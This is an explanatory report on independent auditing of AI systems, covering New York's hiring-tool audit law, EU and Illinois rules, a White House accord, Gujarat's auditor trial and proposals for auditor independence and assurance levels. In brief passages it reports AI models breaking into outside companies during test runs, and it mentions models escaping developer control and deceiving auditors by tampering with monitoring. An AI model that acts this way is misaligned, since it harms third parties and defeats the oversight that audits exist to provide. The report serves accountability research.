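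A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, which they acknowledge is a worst case. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

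Some audits provide almost no information about the tool. The rules let auditors use test data if there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Random scores will average about the same for all groups, however the real tool behaves. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer's audit may include little or no data on its own applicants.

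### How auditors got their data

The rules specify what auditors must calculate, but Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what other evidence they should collect. This gap matters more because most employers lease their tools and do not hold the data, and the law places no duties on the vendors.

Groves et al. (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data. Others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors hindered their access. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded from this that their tools couldn't be biased. One client assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors also reported that people guess ethnicity from names, which the rules forbid.

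The guidance includes so little about sampling that, according to one interviewee, an auditor who did get the data could act in bad faith and pick the rows that gave "stellar results". An outsider could not detect this from the posted summary.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department mostly waited for complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

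The department checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. None of the 17 has been proved, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing companies and having them demonstrate their tools.

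Poor enforcement explains only part of the law's weakness. Even a diligent department would have to accept an audit that used the wrong cut-off score, and it couldn't make an employer abandon a tool for having a low impact ratio.

### Rules for platforms and advanced models

Newer rules and pledges cover much larger companies. In all four regimes below, the company still picks the outside examiner.

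| | Digital Services Act | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Companies that signed it, for their most capable models | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a computing threshold | Six companies that signed it |
| Standard | The Act's duties and any codes the platform has joined | No pass mark; evaluators test for serious risks | The Act's safety rules, including the developer's own framework | Whether the company's own controls work |
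| What the outsider may see | All relevant data and premises | "Adequate" access and information | Everything "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | Not specified |
| What the company publishes | The report, minus confidential material | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risks | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing required |
| After a bad result | The platform must respond to recommendations; the European Commission can fine it | The company must reconsider the risk; the Commission can enforce the underlying law | The state can seek penalties if the developer broke the rules | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

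### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. ChatGPT is now designated under the Act and will need one too. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific improvements and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report.

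Unlike a New York employer, the platform can't ignore an unfavourable opinion. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a negative conclusion on any one duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform with one minor failure can get the same opinion as one with twenty serious ones. Readers have to look at the conclusions on each duty to tell the two apart.

Those conclusions are more reliable for some duties than for others. An auditor can easily check whether a platform keeps a public library of advertisements, as the Act requires. Judging whether the platform's measures against harm to minors are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" is much harder, because the Act sets no threshold for any of those words. Auditors may instead check only that the platform held the right meetings and wrote the right documents. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly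 finds that audit laws in general often leave the meaning of "audit" vague.

The audits and researchers' data access under Article 40 could make up for each other's weaknesses. Auditors can enter the company but work for a firm it pays, while university researchers are more independent but see only the data they requested.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to test any of their models that pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, and to have independent outsiders evaluate those models too.

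A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip the evaluation if it looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

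The Code requires signatories to give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) notes in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. But evaluating a model is much narrower than auditing a company. An evaluator could find that a model gives little help with making a pathogen without learning whether the company follows its own security rules.

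### Illinois and the other states

Illinois was the first US state to require outside safety audits of the most advanced models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. California and New York already had comparable laws on advanced models, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither requires audits.

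The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with affiliated companies, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A company whose models were all trained with less computing than that needs no audit, however capable the models are.

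The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, which require it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This is the risk that a model materially contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An audit under the Act would therefore be of little use for assessing whether a chatbot discriminates or gives dangerous health advice.

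The developer also sets its own risk thresholds, so it could write an undemanding framework, follow it and get a good report. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which should expose a framework that isn't put into practice, but the auditor doesn't have to say whether the thresholds are safe.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require her to work on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. Without notes, she will find it hard to compare a 300-page safety report with what employees tell her a week later.

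The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can. The Act entitles the state's regulators only to the redacted copy.

A negative report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but if it shows that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the company may well worry more about investors and customers reading the report.

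AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, but Carly Tryens, who works there, argues that such laws require security but give little guidance on how to combine it with deep access. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tried one method, testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside protected hardware that kept both AVERI's questions and Google's weights secret. The people who ran the test reported that it needed less than 5% extra computing, and that legal agreements and code review were a much larger burden. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and MINT Research reports that nobody published a safety score. The method could help an Illinois auditor who wants to test a model, but most of the auditor's work will be with documents and staff.

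Other states have so far focused on the auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, describes two California laws of 2026 in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. One starts work on standards for auditors, and the other sets up a state register of them. Virginia told a legislative commission to study licensing. These laws may improve the supply of auditors, but none requires a developer to hire one.

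### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a two-page accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everything.

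The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines, which the companies had agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

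The auditor has no deadline for finishing the audit. She may start work a month before the company has the standards she is supposed to check. Starting early could be useful if she can tell the company that a proposed standard is too vague to audit, but she would then be checking rules she had helped write.

Because the accord requires only an "evaluator", a company might count a narrow project, such as one of OpenAI's embedded assessments, as fulfilling the pledge. The accord also doesn't require the company to publish the results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) warns that when audit reports stay private, the public learns less about both the system and how to audit. The accord's one clear advantage over Illinois's requirement is that the companies should have auditors a year before that requirement begins.

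### Bills in Congress

The best-known federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety work. According to *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026), these organisations would judge whether a company's framework actually keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. This is a harder test than the one in Illinois, and a company with an undemanding framework could fail it.

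The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, and in late October the Transparency Coalition still described federal requirements as being in the future. If Congress passes a law with equivalent audit and reporting requirements, Illinois can designate it, and developers that follow it will then also comply with the state's law. They may therefore avoid a second set of audits.

### The case for and against requiring audits

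The strongest evidence for requiring outside audits by law comes from the hacking incidents of 2026. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public learned of them only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic did not discover that its models had broken into three outside companies until months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. A company that had kept quiet might never have faced questions. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the FRONTIER Act's approach, but he is right that the public had to rely on the companies to disclose the incidents.

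A yearly audit wouldn't necessarily have caught the Anthropic incidents, because an auditor who checks documents could easily miss a few bad test runs among thousands. The auditor would be more likely to notice that nobody was reviewing the records of those runs, which is the kind of weakness an audit of internal controls should find. A mandatory audit also covers companies that would never volunteer for one, and those companies may need it most.

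Cost is a weak objection to mandatory audits of the largest developers. The computing for METR's investigation at OpenAI cost less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins, though salaries and staff time would add a good deal. *AI auditing* argues that mandatory audits could even speed up the technology by making the public trust it, but this is a prediction. Cost is a better objection in hiring, where a small employer may have to pay for an audit of software that it didn't build and can't inspect.

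New York's experience supports the fear that audits will become a formality. An employer could satisfy the city with made-up scores, and some vendors then advertised their audits as proof of fairness. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". In such cases a mandatory audit may be worse than none, because applicants and employers have less reason to ask further questions. The remedy is probably a more demanding law, since voluntary audits have the same weakness and no regulator to correct it.

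The hardest objection to answer is that lawmakers may write immature methods into law and make them hard to change. Designing tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains "notoriously difficult", according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), and experts still disagree about which risks matter most. New York chose one formula, which made results easier to compare but left auditors free to ignore the cut-off scores that employers use. Illinois asks for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can improve over time, but hardly any such standards exist yet for auditing advanced AI. Two Illinois auditors could use quite different methods and produce reports that nobody can compare.

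Lawmakers can write the auditor's access, the deadline for publication and the company's duty to respond into the law before the audit methods are settled, and let a regulator update the tests. Updates can cause delays and extra work, however. One auditor told Groves et al. that this happened when New York City switched from average to median scores while putting its law into effect.

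## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

When a law or pledge requires an outside audit, the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor therefore has to judge a company that can decide not to hire her again.

### How an honest auditor becomes lenient

Many audit findings are matters of judgement, such as whether a flaw is serious or minor, and an auditor paid by the client has a financial reason to decide doubtful cases in the client's favour. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed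 more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

The choice of auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is impartial. Suppose five auditors use different methods, and each has a 20% chance of honestly concluding that a hiring tool is fair. A vendor that asks all five for their likely conclusions has a 67% chance of finding at least one who will approve the tool, and can then hire that auditor.

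A narrow scope can also keep auditors from finding faults. HireVue's auditors, for example, could not have found any in the assessments they did not review. An auditor who takes no money from a company still needs its permission to audit it again. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but concern about future invitations still affected some of its investigators' decisions.

Raji and colleagues point to clear precedents in other industries, where companies compromised their auditors by selecting, paying or employing them.

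### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can help comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state's pollution board. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

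Working with the pollution board, the researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

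Towards the end, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particulates just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the drop.

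About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that is a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

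The pollution result is less secure than the one on false reports, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also far above average. All four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network. Its *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28% for air and water pollutants combined, which hides the weak result for air.

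The trial tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show which rule mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The rules probably depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment a plant could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

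Gujarat adopted random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors statewide in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had helped fund the trial. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues believe the same conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, but they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

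The back-checks worked because two teams with the same instruments should get about the same reading, and the law set limits for those readings. Some AI audits can be checked in the same way. A second auditor could recalculate a New York employer's impact ratios from the same records, or rerun saved test questions on the same version of a model. This would probably catch made-up scores, and it might cost less than sending a chemist back to a factory. But no instrument measures whether a company's safety framework is adequate. Two honest auditors may disagree about it, so a bonus for agreeing with the checker would reward conformity more than accuracy.

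Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. In the trial's first year, the 42 certified firms that audited the plants all did the same kind of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised non-profits and government institutes working on the most advanced AI models had only a few hundred full-time staff. Apollo mainly tests for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks, so a lottery could easily assign the wrong one. A lottery seems much more practical for hiring software, where many statisticians could do the calculations. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to understand a client.

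Plant owners in Gujarat had reason to fear an accurate report, because in the year before the trial the board had ordered electricity or water cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants. A New York employer, by contrast, can keep using its tool no matter how low the published ratio is. Independent auditors might therefore make AI audits more accurate without improving the systems.

The gain may also be smaller. Gujarat's auditors invented readings on a large scale, and nobody has shown that AI auditors generally do this. More likely problems, like an overly narrow question or a softened finding, are harder to detect with a back-check.

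### Who could pay instead

Donations and fees from AI companies currently fund most of the organisations that assess advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying, but they don't recommend a particular one because the evidence is so limited.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Whom the auditor still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Usually the auditee | The auditee, for fees and access |
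| Non-profit that refuses fees | Donors, sometimes with free computing from the auditee | Donors, and the auditee for access |
| Levy or pooled fund | The whole industry | Whoever runs the fund |
| Insurer's auditor | The insurer | The insurer |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Politicians |
| Licensed private verifier | Whoever the law names | The licensing body, and the auditee if it can choose |

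Commercial audit firms have the clearest conflict of interest. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm whose only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each. It could lower that share by taking on other clients, which is easier for a large accounting firm than for a small specialist. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital will have a large influence on what an AI audit becomes. Audit firms gain business when a law requires audits, so their arguments for such laws deserve the same caution as AI companies' arguments against them.

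Non-profits like METR that take no fees from the company have less reason to please it, but a group whose donors fear an AI disaster may lean towards finding danger. If a non-profit also relies on the company for free computing, as METR did at OpenAI, the company could severely limit an investigation by withholding the computing power, without formally refusing access.

A levy comes closest to Gujarat's central fund. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, enough for about ten audits at $1 million each. It would protect the auditors only if the companies had no control over the people who spent the money.

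Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural buyers of audits because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this idea. An insurer cares mainly about harms that lead to claims. It would want to know whether an AI agent might delete a customer's files, but it might care much less about a hiring tool whose rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected.

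The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress to license private verifiers, would put a government body between the company and its auditor. This would help if that body checked the verifiers' work and removed lenient ones. Otherwise, companies could shop around among licensed verifiers, much as Gujarat's plants did among certified auditors.

### Government testers and political pressure

A government institute doesn't need an AI company's money, but its staff answer to politicians who may want the country's AI industry to succeed. This can weaken the institute's independence, as it has at the US testing centre CAISI, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

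The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the government had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to the president's science and technology director and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited to help run the centre about six months before.

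Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Defenders reply that the centre may gain influence and perhaps money. Both would help, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

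The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Neither report shows that anyone changed a finding or that the White House ordered the centre to stop publishing. But outsiders can't check the centre's independence if they can't read its results. A law that set a publication deadline and gave the director a fixed term would protect that independence better than a friendly administration would.

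### AVERI's principles and assurance levels

The most detailed proposal for auditing the leading developers is a framework by Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI. Under the framework's eight principles, auditors should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They should examine the whole company, state how confident they are in their conclusions, and have deep but secure access. Their conclusions should lapse when the system changes significantly. The other three principles are that auditors should be independent experts, use rigorous methods that others can repeat, and report clearly.

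To describe an auditor's confidence, the framework uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor does | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system and relies heavily on the company's statements | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeats some of the company's tests, reads internal records and interviews staff | Problems in areas she didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
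| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has white-box access to all models and can examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Works with other independent teams, inspects without warning and verifies hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI, and recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art reach AAL-2 soon. They describe AAL-4 as strong enough to verify an international treaty. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

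The levels would make it harder for a company to present a three-week test as proof that it is safe. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI, with its limited access, looks closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2. But a level measures confidence in the finding, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude that the safeguards are terrible, or that the company followed an undemanding policy. The scale also combines time, access and scope, which don't always go together. METR's investigators had only six days on site at OpenAI but saw detailed records that an AAL-1 auditor might never get.

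Many of the people who wrote the paper have an interest in the market it would create. They include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which assess AI companies, and from UL Solutions, a commercial testing firm. Someone without a stake in that market should decide which level the law requires, though the writers' interest is no reason to reject the levels themselves.

The paper's independence rules would partly constrain these organisations. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, their firms could not sell it consulting services, and people would have to wait before moving between the two. Many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, so they could still do narrow technical work if they disclosed their holdings. At AAL-3 and above, the audited company could not pay the auditor.

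### Standards for the auditors themselves

*Who Audits the Auditors?* draws on a catalogue of people and organisations, 152 anonymous survey responses and ten interviews with industry leaders. It found no widely used standards for audits. Its recommendations include mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings for peer review, and a role for the people an AI system is most likely to harm. It also recommends formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them. The survey is a good guide to what auditors think they need, but people who audit for a living stand to gain from mandatory audits.

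ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate concerns the company's policies and procedures, so it doesn't show that a particular AI system, such as a hiring tool, is accurate or fair.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is more relevant to tests of models. Adan and colleagues summarise its minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to send the model any queries they choose, and they need enough time and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. They must control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. Their payment can't depend on the findings, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Readers can use these conditions to compare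 evaluations whose contracts are secret. But the forum's founders include METR, Transluce and AVERI, so the evaluators are largely setting their own standard.

Accreditation alone may achieve little. Gujarat's pollution auditors already needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the state pollution board could revoke their certification for false reports. They still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

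So someone has to check auditors' work as well as their qualifications. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board checks the auditors of listed companies. Congress created it after the Enron accounting scandal, and it can investigate and fine auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It could, for example, give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat the audit, much like Gujarat's back-checks. This would work best if the first auditor didn't know which audits would be repeated.

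### Who is able to audit

Even with good rules, there may be too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff at the time and Apollo 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. They propose training academics, who have many of the necessary skills, and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. They also warn that small auditors may decline to audit the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit could cost far more than the fee.

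Existing auditors are concentrated in a few countries. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that outsiders had tested before its release. Chinese data laws and American security rules make it hard for an auditor from one country to examine the other's systems.

Adan and colleagues studied who controls AI evaluation in Africa. They found 12 projects from late 2022 to 2025 with enough documentation to study. For each, they mainly asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computing, data, money and access to models.

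In some projects, African researchers supplied data or languages for tests that others designed. In others, they designed the tests but relied on outsiders for the resources to run them. In a third group, they controlled the design and at least some of the resources but lacked the money to expand or continue the work. Researchers who designed a test without controlling the resources had at most partial independence. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

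The same division appeared in 2025, when government institutes from several countries tested AI agents together. Singapore and the UK led the testing, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published documents don't show Kenya running any models, but it may have been able to.

The study used a small sample and relied on public documents, so it can't show how common each arrangement is. Still, the problem affects people outside the research community. For example, tests in English could miss that a chatbot helps fraudsters in Kiswahili, and a Kenyan auditor who suspects this needs to be able to run her own tests without waiting for an institute abroad to investigate.

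An evaluator can start work with computing credits from a company, but the company can withdraw them. Adan and colleagues therefore count evaluators who rely on such credits as having only partial control of their resources. They count a research grant as full control for as long as it lasts. By that rule, METR had only partial control of the computing it used at OpenAI.
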